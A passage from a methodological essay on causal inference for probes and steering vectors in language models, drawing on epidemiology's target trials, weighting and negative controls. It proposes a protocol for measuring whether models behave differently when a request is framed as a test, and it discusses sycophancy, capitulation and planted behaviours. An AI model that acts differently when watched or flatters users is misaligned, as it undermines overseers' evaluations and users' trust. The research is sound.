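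Feldman and colleagues construct X̃ by representing each text as a list of numbers and subtracting from each number whatever T predicts. In simulations based on 607,500 steered texts, adjusting for X̃ gave much less bias than adjusting for the full list. However, this method can't correct for steering that isn't tight. If steering towards civility also makes comments longer on average, then T predicts length. The subtraction removes that average difference from the controls, so the estimated effect of civility includes the effect of length. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the responses were generated from X̃ itself.

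### A vector for "expected" or for the letter C

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a bundled vector in practice in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They used NormBank, a collection of behaviours in social settings, each labelled taboo, normal or expected. The prompt asked the model to choose A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. They computed the vector as the difference in mean activations between situations with different labels, at the last position before the answer. Because each label always had the same letter, "expected" and "C" always occurred together (ρ = 1), and the vector could have contained either.

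They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now stands for "expected", a vector that encodes the meaning should favour A, while one that encodes the letter should still favour C. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the favoured answer against the one the vector pushes away from, with both answers identified first by the old letters and then by the current meanings. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

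| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect by old letter | Effect by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

We can roughly divide the original effect if we assume that the vector has a letter part and a meaning part, that each part raises one option and lowers another by the same amount, and that the two parts add up. Averaged over the last three rows, in which two labels swap letters, the first column of effects then gives the letter part (3.63) and the second gives the meaning part (0.92). Their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 that Gao and colleagues measured with the original letters, so the letter accounts for about 80% of the effect.

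The part of the vector responsible for the letter effect is also small. Gao and colleagues identified the directions along which a slight change in the activation most alters the model's preference between letters. The vector's component in those directions has 15.4% of the vector's squared length and keeps 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder keeps 1.0%. They also traced the effect to the answer options. It practically vanished when they computed the vector at the end of the description of the situation, before the options appear.

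The vectors from Qwen2.5-7B were an exception, because they followed the meaning more than the letter. So did the vectors for Social Chemistry 101, another collection of social judgments, under all five reassignments. The choice of layer may explain this second exception, because those vectors came from middle layers, and on NormBank the letter dominated only in later layers.

Multiple-choice tests can also mislead because a steering vector may affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for Llama-2 on both multiple-choice and open questions. The refusal vector made the model choose refusing options much more often but did not increase refusals in free text. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, increased sycophancy in free text but not in multiple-choice answers.

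### Removing a direction

A steering vector shows what the model does when a researcher pushes it. To find out whether the model needs a direction in its ordinary work, a researcher can remove the direction instead. This is called ablation, and for a direction w of length 1 it replaces h with

h − (w · h)w.

The idea goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

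Confounded data affects ablation too. Let u and v_N have length 1 and stand at right angles, and let w point along u + 0.8v_N, as it does for a difference of means at ρ = 0.9. Removing w turns the target's contribution u into

0.39u − 0.49v_N.

About two fifths of the target's signal survives, and texts with the target now appear to have less of the nuisance than before. The nuisance may therefore be the cause of any change in the model's behaviour, and if the behaviour does not change, enough of the target may have remained to sustain it.

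Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, introduced a measure for each of these failures. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. They tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb must agree with the subject. The target is the subject's grammatical number (singular "boy"), and the nuisance is the number of the noun before the gap (plural "keys"). After each intervention, they used separate validation probes, trained on sentences in which the two properties were unrelated, to read both properties from the edited activation.

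If the intervention is supposed to turn singular into plural, completeness is the probability p that the validation probe assigns to "plural". If it is supposed to erase the subject's number, the ideal value of p is 0.5, and

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|.

A probe that is still 90% sure of one value after the erasure gives a completeness of 0.2. For selectivity, let q be the probability that the other probe assigns to "plural" for the nuisance. Then

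selectivity = 1 − |q(after) − q(before)| / m,

where m is the largest shift possible from the starting value. A shift from 0.9 to 0.6 gives 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability near zero.

The table shows four of the six methods in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable strength.

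| Method | Approach | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets the opposite value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets the opposite value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger settings made the interventions more complete but eventually less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. Amnesic probing uses INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activation. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the activation across their decision boundaries instead of removing their directions.

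Canby and colleagues suggest that the large gap between these two comes from erasure. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence with the opposite grammatical number, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. An erased activation therefore corresponds to no possible input, and the validation probes, which were trained on real sentences, may respond to it unpredictably. The measurement may therefore account for some of the low completeness. The selectivity scores cover only one nuisance variable.

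*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small Pythia model. Its own method, HDMI, was usually more reliable than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Probes and steering vectors come from the same examples, and researchers often use one direction for both. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions, from a version of the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means, on three models. They set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes were near the discriminant and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

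For truthfulness, steering reversed the order. The best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two were about equally strong. In 59 of 60 cases (ten layers, three models and both concepts), the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

A good probe avoids directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label, even if the target also appears there, whereas a good steering vector reproduces the full change that the target makes. When the data are confounded, a difference-of-means vector may therefore steer more strongly than a discriminant partly because it keeps nuisances that the discriminant downweights. This is possible even if both vectors disturb neutral text equally.

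A probe can be highly accurate even when steering along its direction has no detectable effect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes at eight training checkpoints for each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, even at the first checkpoint. But adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four it pushed the model away from the right answer, and in one it helped, which could easily be chance among so many tests.

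Early in training, the larger models' own answers were barely better than guessing, so the probes were probably detecting something plainly visible in the prompt that the models had not yet learned to use. Another direction might have worked, since Xun tested only the probe's own direction, and Sadeghi and Becker's experiment suggests that this is often a poor choice.

### Which parts of a probe matter?

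Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided one probe into parts to see which of them affect behaviour. The probe separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98 when the prompt tells the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to a small change in the feature. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also at the top of the other.

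They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the edits had not simply broken it.

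The contrast is real but smaller than these figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shares were 12.2% and 8.5%. A feature can also have a matching direction without being active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When the researchers accounted for activity by choosing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's actual scores, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the 16 features shared by both rankings did.

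The probe's direction as a whole did affect the model's answers, since removing it changed 18.1% of them. The error in this case was inferring from the probe's weights which features the model uses.

Removing the shared features did not make the model honest either. It changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to carry evidence for the answer "True", and without it the model answers "False" more often, whether or not that is correct.

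### Does a better probe predict a stronger effect?

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the model uses a direction, but it could still be a useful sign. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) offer some evidence that it is. They studied capitulation, in which a model answers correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. Eight models answered trivia questions from a pool of 568 and then faced four kinds of objection: plain doubt, an appeal to authority, an emotional reaction and a reference to what other people think.

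The researchers used questions on which a model gave in to one objection but resisted another. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model resisted from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences across questions. This removes any influence of the question's difficulty. They decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be usable. They then removed one direction from each of three models and measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer on new questions.

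| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in abandoned answers, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B the rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a probe clears the threshold predicts whether its direction matters. Three directions, each from a different model, are weak evidence for this. The interval for the smallest model includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may have mattered as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Llama excludes such a fall, but 13% of Llama's answers degenerated into repetition, both with and without the ablation.

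The difference-of-means vector in Qwen2.5-7B probably also contains some of the difference in wording between plain and emotional objections. The model faced each kind of objection only once per question, so when it gave in once and resisted once on the same question, the two objections were always of different kinds. On 49 questions only the plain objection overturned the answer, and on 15 only the emotional one did.

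As a check, the researchers computed a separate direction within each kind of objection. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarities between these directions were all positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50, so the directions seem to share something besides the wording of an objection. But the experiment can't show how much of the 4.8 points is due to this shared part.

### Activations that no prompt produces

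Even a steering vector that contains no nuisance features can move an activation to a value that no prompt would produce. The experiment then shows how the model responds to an artificial state, which may differ from how it works normally. This is a serious problem if the estimand is the effect of a concept as the model ordinarily represents it, though it matters little to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour.

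Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the changes that prompts cause. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A second version shuffled the translations among the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then edited the model's activations on the shuffled prompt to try to restore the right answer. For reference, they copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at a chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows how much of that reference effect each edit achieved when applied only at the chosen layer.

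| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| add the steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The vector therefore did not work by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces at that position. The failure of the copied activation is weaker evidence, because the chosen layers were early and the correct prompt's information about the task may still have been at other token positions, which Shih and colleagues did not copy.

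The direction of such a large push did not always matter much. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had almost no effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three other structured vectors, including one for a different task, did slightly better than the task's own vector (61% to 67%), while a random one reached 17.5%.

In the same study, one edit does act like a change in what the model has stored. The researchers trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its current state after each one. One bit of that state depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation but left the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered bit 80% and 91% of the time in the two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not happen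 if the edit merely favoured one answer.

Edits much smaller than these steering vectors can also leave the natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a short proof for edits that copy single coordinates from one activation to another. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within a distance of 1 from their centre, the origin, and two of them are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of the first into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

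In the worst case, intervening on a combination of two directions produces the expected result for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues described this "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It requires one direction that varies with the concept but has no influence on later layers, and another that could influence the answer but stays the same on all normal prompts.

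For example, let a be 1 on prompts of type A and −1 on prompts of type B, and suppose no later layer uses it. Let b be 0 on all prompts, and suppose a positive b would make the model give the answer for type A. The activations (a, b) are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A researcher takes the diagonal direction, halfway between a and b, and replaces the type-B activation's position along it with that of the type-A activation. This gives

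(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Now b is 1, a value it never normally takes, and the answer switches to A. Copying a alone has no effect because the model doesn't use a, and copying b alone has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0. Yet the diagonal direction appears to store the type of prompt, and a probe along it would classify the prompts perfectly.

A difference of means would not produce this illusion here, because it points only along *a*. The risk is greater when researchers search for whichever direction has the desired effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues disputed how often the illusion occurs in practice, and that later work found unnatural activations to be common but sometimes harmless.

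One proposed remedy is to steer along a path of natural activations. If the activations for a gradually changing quantity lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through activations the model does not normally produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports this for a model prompted with numbers from distributions with different averages. Steering in a straight line produced predictions that fitted none of the intended distributions, while steering along the curve produced predictions much closer to them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) develops the same approach for four other tasks.

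Keeping activations natural does not separate features that always occur together in the dataset. If every test prompt has an exam layout and every ordinary prompt is free-form, then a path of natural activations from one group to the other changes both the layout and the purpose.

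## What would emulating a randomized trial add?

If every test prompt in a dataset has an exam layout, researchers have to fix the problem by changing how they choose and compare prompts. When epidemiologists can't settle a causal question with a trial, they can use trial emulation. They write the protocol of the randomized trial they would like to run, called the target trial, and then design their analysis of the available data to match it.

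### The parts of a protocol

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, illustrate the procedure with the question of whether hormone therapy after menopause causes breast cancer. Their protocol has seven parts:

- Eligibility: women within five years of menopause who have never had cancer and have not used hormones for two years.
- Strategies: start hormone therapy and stay on it unless a serious illness occurs, or take none.
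- Assignment: at random, and the women know which strategy they got.
- Follow-up: from assignment until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or the end of five years, whichever comes first.
- Outcome: a diagnosis of breast cancer within five years.
- Estimand: the effect of assignment to a strategy, or the effect of actually following it.
- Analysis: a comparison of the five-year risks, with adjustment for whatever predicts dropping out or stopping treatment.

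In a trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up happen at the same moment, called time zero. Medical records contain no such moment, so the researcher has to choose one, such as the day a woman starts therapy. The researcher then classifies each woman by what she does at time zero and adjusts for the differences between women who start therapy and those who don't.

A bad choice of time zero can bias a result as much as confounding can. In *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) imagine a study of aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. The analyst puts everyone who filled at least three aspirin prescriptions in the aspirin group. If filling three prescriptions takes a year, nobody in that group can have died in the first year, so aspirin will seem to prolong life even if it has no effect.

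This error can strongly bias the results of real studies. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With the error, the hazard ratio was 0.56, which would mean the treatment nearly halved the risk. With time zero set as in a trial, it was 1.12 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.28), which agreed with the actual trial. Such errors are also common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one bias caused by the investigators' design choices.

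*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, turns the procedure into a 21-item checklist, the 2025 TARGET statement. Researchers using it report each part of the target trial alongside how they carried it out with their data, so that readers can see where the two differ. They also report the assumptions behind their estimate.

Neither the procedure nor the checklist removes confounding. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because it suggests a closer resemblance to a randomized trial than observational data can achieve.

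### A protocol for evaluation awareness

No interpretability study appears to have used trial emulation by name. The nearest work uses other parts of causal inference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims by rung on Pearl's ladder of causation, and Joshi and colleagues call on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. The protocol in the table is therefore a proposal. It is meant to measure whether presenting a request as a test changes a probe's score and the model's refusals, separately from any effect of exam layout. The last column gives the closest match in the usual dataset of exam questions and chat messages.

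| Part | Trial to run | Closest match in the usual dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | requests that make sense as a test item and as a user's question, in exam layout and in free form; two people judge this before any rewriting | all prompts within a shared range of lengths |
| Strategies | add a sentence that presents the request as a test, or one that presents it as a user's need | come from an exam collection, or from a chat collection |
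| Assignment | every request gets both sentences in both layouts; a random draw picks the wording | the choice of source, then adjustment for length and topic |
| Time zero | the first token at which the two versions differ | the first token of the prompt |
| Follow-up | to the end of the prompt for the score; to the end of the reply, or 500 tokens, for refusals | the same |
| Outcome | the score of a fixed probe at the prompt's last token and at one fixed layer; refusal, according to a grader who does not see the added sentence | the same |
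| Estimand | the average difference between the two sentences, over both layouts and all wordings | the difference between the two collections |
| Analysis | the average difference within requests; every run counts | the difference after matching or weighting |

The two columns differ most in the strategies. Nobody could assign a request to "come from an exam collection", because that would change its subject, layout and purpose at once. Hernán and Robins raise the same objection to comparing women who have used hormones for years with women who never have, since no trial could assign women to those groups.

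Time zero in the protocol determines what the analysis may adjust for. In models such as Llama, tokens cannot affect activations at earlier positions, so the activations before time zero are identical in both versions. The added sentence may affect all later activations. If that sentence comes first, the activations at the words of the request are also consequences of the treatment, and subtracting a "topic" component measured there could remove part of the effect, so the topic label should come from the original request. The last token should also be the same in both versions, because a different final word would change the activation by itself. The marker that ends the user's turn could serve as this shared token.

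Development and the trial need separate requests. A researcher with 1,000 requests could use 300 to train the probe and choose the layer, the grader's instructions and the method for computing the confidence interval. The researcher would then record all these choices in a dated file before running the model on any of the other 700. Because Noël's directions depended so much on the wording, the trial should also use framing sentences that were not used to train the probe.

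A steering trial would need the same schedule. It might compare two strategies, steering strengths of α = 0 and α = 4, with the vector added at one fixed layer from the prompt's last token onwards. The file would record the vector, the layer and both strengths.

Even a perfect trial of this kind might answer a slightly different question from the one developers care about. Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin (2024), in *Ideal trials, target trials and actual randomized trials*, distinguish the target trial from the ideal trial, which would answer the real question if there were no practical limits. Their example is a study of breastfeeding and asthma meant to advise the parents of all newborns who can be breastfed. The study recruited infants at 11 to 15 months whose parents could read English. A target trial that copies such restrictions is easier to emulate, but it hides the resulting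 bias.

A target trial tailored to the available data still differs from the ideal trial. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* states the common view that assignment is the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation, which may be true when the target trial is tailored in this way. For evaluation awareness, the ideal trial would run the same tasks in real safety tests and in real deployment, because a model might respond strongly to a sentence that announces a test and still fail to notice an unannounced test.

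### Choosing the layer and strength by the result

Suppose a researcher tries a steering vector at five layers and four strengths, and the vector has no effect on refusals in any of the 20 settings. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will be about 5.6 points on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one estimate will be significant at the 5% level. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the largest estimate would still be too high on average. The dated file prevents this because the researcher may search the development requests freely but then tests only one setting on the rest.

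In *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE*, Noma (2026) lists choosing a statistical model after seeing the treatment effects as a frequent mistake in medical emulations. Steering results can be just as sensitive to such choices. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found an intermediate direction that steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. The gain shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched, and it also depended on the layer and how the vector was applied.

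Choosing the steering strength by its side effects is a more difficult case. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models trained in different ways to have the same planted behaviour. It used a coherence grader to set the strength for each model, so the models often received different strengths. Similarly, a doctor may raise each patient's dose until side effects appear, and a trial can test that rule as a strategy. But the trial then estimates the effect of the rule, which may differ from the effect of a common dose. In an informal check, giving all models in a group the lowest strength tended to reduce the high scores, while giving them the highest did not raise the low ones. The comparison between models therefore depended partly on the rule used to set the strength.

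### Leaving out incoherent replies and rejected edits

Strong steering can make a model write nonsense, and it seems natural to exclude such replies. In the table's invented example of 100 requests, the steering vector causes no refusals but garbles many of the compliant replies, which are longer than the refusals.

| | Refuses | Complies | Incoherent | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
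| No steering | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% |
| Steering | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |

Analyzing only the coherent replies would yield a 20-percentage-point rise in refusals. Hernán and Robins rule out such exclusions because eligibility may not depend on anything that happens after assignment, even in a randomized trial. Hansford and colleagues give the example of a knee replacement study that included only patients who returned a questionnaire 12 months after surgery. This restriction causes bias if the type of operation affects who responds and something else, such as persistent pain, affects both response and outcome.

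The simplest remedy is to report all three kinds of reply for all 100 requests, which shows no change in refusals and a loss of 40 useful answers. A researcher can also run each request with and without steering and keep only the requests whose replies are coherent both times. Medical trials can't do the equivalent, because nobody can tell which patients would have stayed in the study under either treatment. Here that leaves 60 requests, 30 of which are refused either way, so the estimated effect on refusals is correctly zero. This result applies only to those 60 requests, and a different steering strength would leave a different set.

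Studies that take coherence into account should therefore explain how they do it. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that its steering method outperforms others, especially "when controlling for high-coherence completions". Allowing every method the same share of incoherent replies, and counting all replies, would avoid the problem. If the incoherent replies were dropped instead, the problem would remain because each method would be tested on a different set of requests.

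Rejected edits, such as those in Klein's study, raise a similar difficulty. Suppose 60 of 100 edits are easy and shift a probe's score by 0.1, while the other 40 require heavy rewriting and shift it by 0.4. If the judges reject all the heavy ones, the average effect falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The judges might be right to reject them, because heavy rewriting may also change the target, but they might also be removing the texts on which the probe is most sensitive. Reporting the result with and without the filter, as Klein did, shows how much the filter changes the estimate.

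### Randomizing the text itself

Assigning texts to readers at random does not make the texts comparable. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) explains this for experiments on people. If a coin toss decides whether a reader sees a comment with or without profanity, the two groups of readers are alike on average. The comments still differ in topic and hostility, so the experiment measures the effect of profanity together with the effects of those other differences. In studies of language models, the "reader" is the same network in every run, so all the confounding comes from the texts.

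Their solution changes which texts enter the experiment. They took 21,630 comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab, 42% of which contained profanity, and described each by 768 numbers from a small language model. They then calculated how often to accept each comment so that all 768 averages were the same with and without profanity, while keeping the selection as close as possible to the original mix. In simulated experiments with 1,000 readers, sampling from the original mix gave a bias of more than 2.5 standard errors. Balancing the averages removed this bias, but the simulation generated the readers' ratings from the same 768 numbers, so it could not show what happens when readers react to something those numbers miss.

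Ben-Michael and Branson also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrite the profane comments without profanity. About 6% of the rewrites still contained some. The others had stylistic quirks, such as frequent use of "foolish", a word that occurs in only 0.05% of the real comments. A probe trained on pairs of original and rewritten comments could learn to recognize Gemini's style. To prevent this, a researcher can have the same model write both versions, so that its style appears in both. This still assumes that the model changes only what it was told to change.

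In a factorial design, the researcher sets several attributes independently. For the evaluation question, each of the four combinations of purpose (test or not) and layout (exam or free form) would make up a quarter of the prompts. Purpose and layout then agree half the time (ρ = 0.5), and the difference of means no longer contains a layout component. Ten two-valued attributes would give 1,024 combinations, but the texts need not cover them all. If a separate coin toss sets every attribute in each of 1,000 texts, the correlation between any two attributes will typically be within about 0.03 of zero.

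The design fails if some combinations make no sense, or if each combination comes from a different source, as in Devbunova's four groups. Averaging can also hide an interaction. If a test announcement raises the score by 0.9 in free form and by 0.1 in exam layout, the average effect is 0.5, which is far from the effect in either format.

### Matching and weighting existing texts

A researcher can match each existing text that has the target to one that lacks it but is similar in other ways, as Devbunova did for length. Matching is easy to check, but it balances only measured attributes. It also discards texts without a match, so the estimate may no longer apply to the original collection.

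Weighting keeps all the texts and gives more influence to the rare combinations. Noma gives the usual formula,

weight = P(A = a) / P(A = a | L),

where a is the text's own value of the exposure A, and L stands for the measured confounders. Take the earlier example of 1,000 texts in which target and nuisance agree 90% of the time. A text of a common kind, with both or neither, gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a text of a rare kind gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 450 texts with both attributes then count as 250, and so do the 50 with the target only. All four groups have equal influence, and the difference of means is u, the contribution of the target alone.

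Weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 360. At 99% agreement, the same 1,000 texts would have an effective sample size of only about 40, and at 100% there would be no rare texts to weight.

Real texts differ in far more than one nuisance. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, combine weights with a model that predicts the outcome, so that the estimate is right if either of the two is right. Some of the text always remains undescribed, and they bound the resulting error:

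|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C.

Here σ measures how badly the model predicts the outcome, ν measures how large the weights are, and C is the researcher's judgment of how much the omitted features could matter. The ratio |effect| / (σν) is the value of C at which the true effect might have the opposite sign. In the example with one nuisance, ν is 2 when target and nuisance are unrelated and 3.3 when they agree 90% of the time, so for the same estimate, that value of C is 40% lower. A richer description of the text reduces σ but usually increases ν, because it makes the target easier to predict.

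### Minimal edits

Editing only the target property of a text produces an ideal match for the original. Amini and colleagues trained gender probes whose accuracy fell from above 90% to about 60% on rewritten Spanish sentences. They then trained new probes on the original and rewritten sentences together, and these scored considerably above 60% but well below the original accuracy. Some gender information was therefore readable apart from the usual context, though less than the first probes suggested.

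The edited sentences gave a better vector for grammatical gender but not for number. Amini and colleagues added each of their two estimates to a word's activation and measured how far the model's predictions then diverged from those for the edited sentence. For the gender of articles and similar words, the average divergence fell from 4.85 to 1.09 with the naive difference of means, which uses unedited texts, and to 0.67 with the paired one. For singular and plural, it fell from 6.93 to 1.92 with the naive estimate and to 2.05 with the paired one. The benefit of editing probably depends on how closely an attribute is tied to its context.

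Edits fail when they change more than intended or produce sentences unlike those the model normally processes. Nobody can edit a fixed attribute, such as the grammatical gender of the Spanish noun *puente*.

### Erasing a named nuisance

When rewriting takes too much work, a researcher can try to remove the nuisance variable from the activations. INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, removes it one direction at a time. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes it in one step, making the smallest average change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the nuisance label better than a constant guess.

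On confounded data this can overcorrect. Suppose a score computed from the erased activations equals aT + bN plus noise, where T is the target and N the nuisance. After a complete linear erasure, the score has no correlation with N in that dataset. Because T and N are themselves correlated, this requires

b + (2ρ − 1)a = 0.

When the target and the nuisance agree in 90% of cases, b = −0.8a. Changing the nuisance would shift a difference-of-means score 0.8 times as much as changing the target. It shifts the erased score by the same proportion, but in the opposite direction. For example, if most surgeons in a set of biographies are men, changing a person from a woman to a man would lower the erased score for "surgeon".

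Klein's erased probes avoided this because Klein removed the difference that the nuisance makes within each target class. In the simple model, that difference is the nuisance's own vector v. Weighting the texts before the erasure would also work. If target and nuisance always agree, neither method works, and erasing the nuisance erases the target too. Linear erasure also leaves any information that only a nonlinear probe could find, and it removes only a nuisance that someone has identified and labelled.

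### When to randomize outright

For many probing questions, a real experiment is easy enough to run that there is no reason to emulate one. The 1,000 requests in two layouts, each with 12 framing sentences, make 24,000 prompts. At 200 tokens each, they total about 5 million tokens, which one graphics processor can run through a small model in less than a day. Checking the 1,000 rewritten layouts at one minute each would take a person about 17 hours, so checking costs more than computing. Drawing the wordings at random matters more here than choosing requests at random, because every request can receive every treatment. A protocol is still worthwhile, since randomization does not prevent a researcher from choosing the best layer afterwards or dropping incoherent replies.

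Emulating a randomized trial is more useful where nobody can set the exposure. Editing a prompt's text can't change whether it really was a safety test, because that depends on the prompt's history. Records of harmful behaviour by deployed agents are rare, and an invented incident may lack whatever caused the real one. The same difficulty arises when comparing models that developers trained on different data, and overcoming it is more expensive because assigning the data at random means training more models.

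In such cases, researchers could borrow another practice from medicine. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* compares an analysis of Swedish patient records with a randomized trial of the same question. With language models, a researcher could estimate the effect of layout on a probe's score twice, once from natural prompts with matching or weighting and once by rewriting the same prompts in a different layout. If the two estimates disagree, the adjustment has missed something, and there is little reason to trust it for attributes that nobody can randomize.

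## What can negative controls rule out?

When no experiment is available to check an adjustment, a researcher can use a negative control, which is a test for an effect where none can exist. Any effect it shows must come from bias or chance. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out rules for using negative controls in epidemiology in 2010. Several routine checks on probes and steering vectors, such as shuffled labels and random directions, are also negative controls, and the same rules show which biases each can detect.

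### The control must share the bias

A negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome. Older people who get a flu vaccine go to hospital less often during the flu season, but they may be healthier to begin with. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that made the same comparison before the season, when the vaccine could not have prevented flu. The association between vaccination and hospitalization was virtually the same, so better health probably explains much of the apparent benefit. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives a similar example from a study of US veterans. A COVID-19 vaccine is not thought to affect infection in the first ten days, so a method that finds an effect in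 that period must be biased.

The flu control works because frailty sends people to hospital before the flu season as well as during it. Admissions for wasp stings would be a poor control, since vaccinated and unvaccinated people could have equal rates of stings and still differ in frailty. We can write the two associations as

main comparison = effect + bias

control comparison = 0 + control bias,

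and the second is informative about the first only if the same confounder produces both biases.

Even a well-chosen control can mislead. According to *Negative controls*, two opposing biases can cancel so that the control shows no association, and measurement error can create an association in the control when the main comparison has no confounding. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore recommends naming the suspected source of bias and its expected direction before choosing a control.

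### Five controls on one confounded probe

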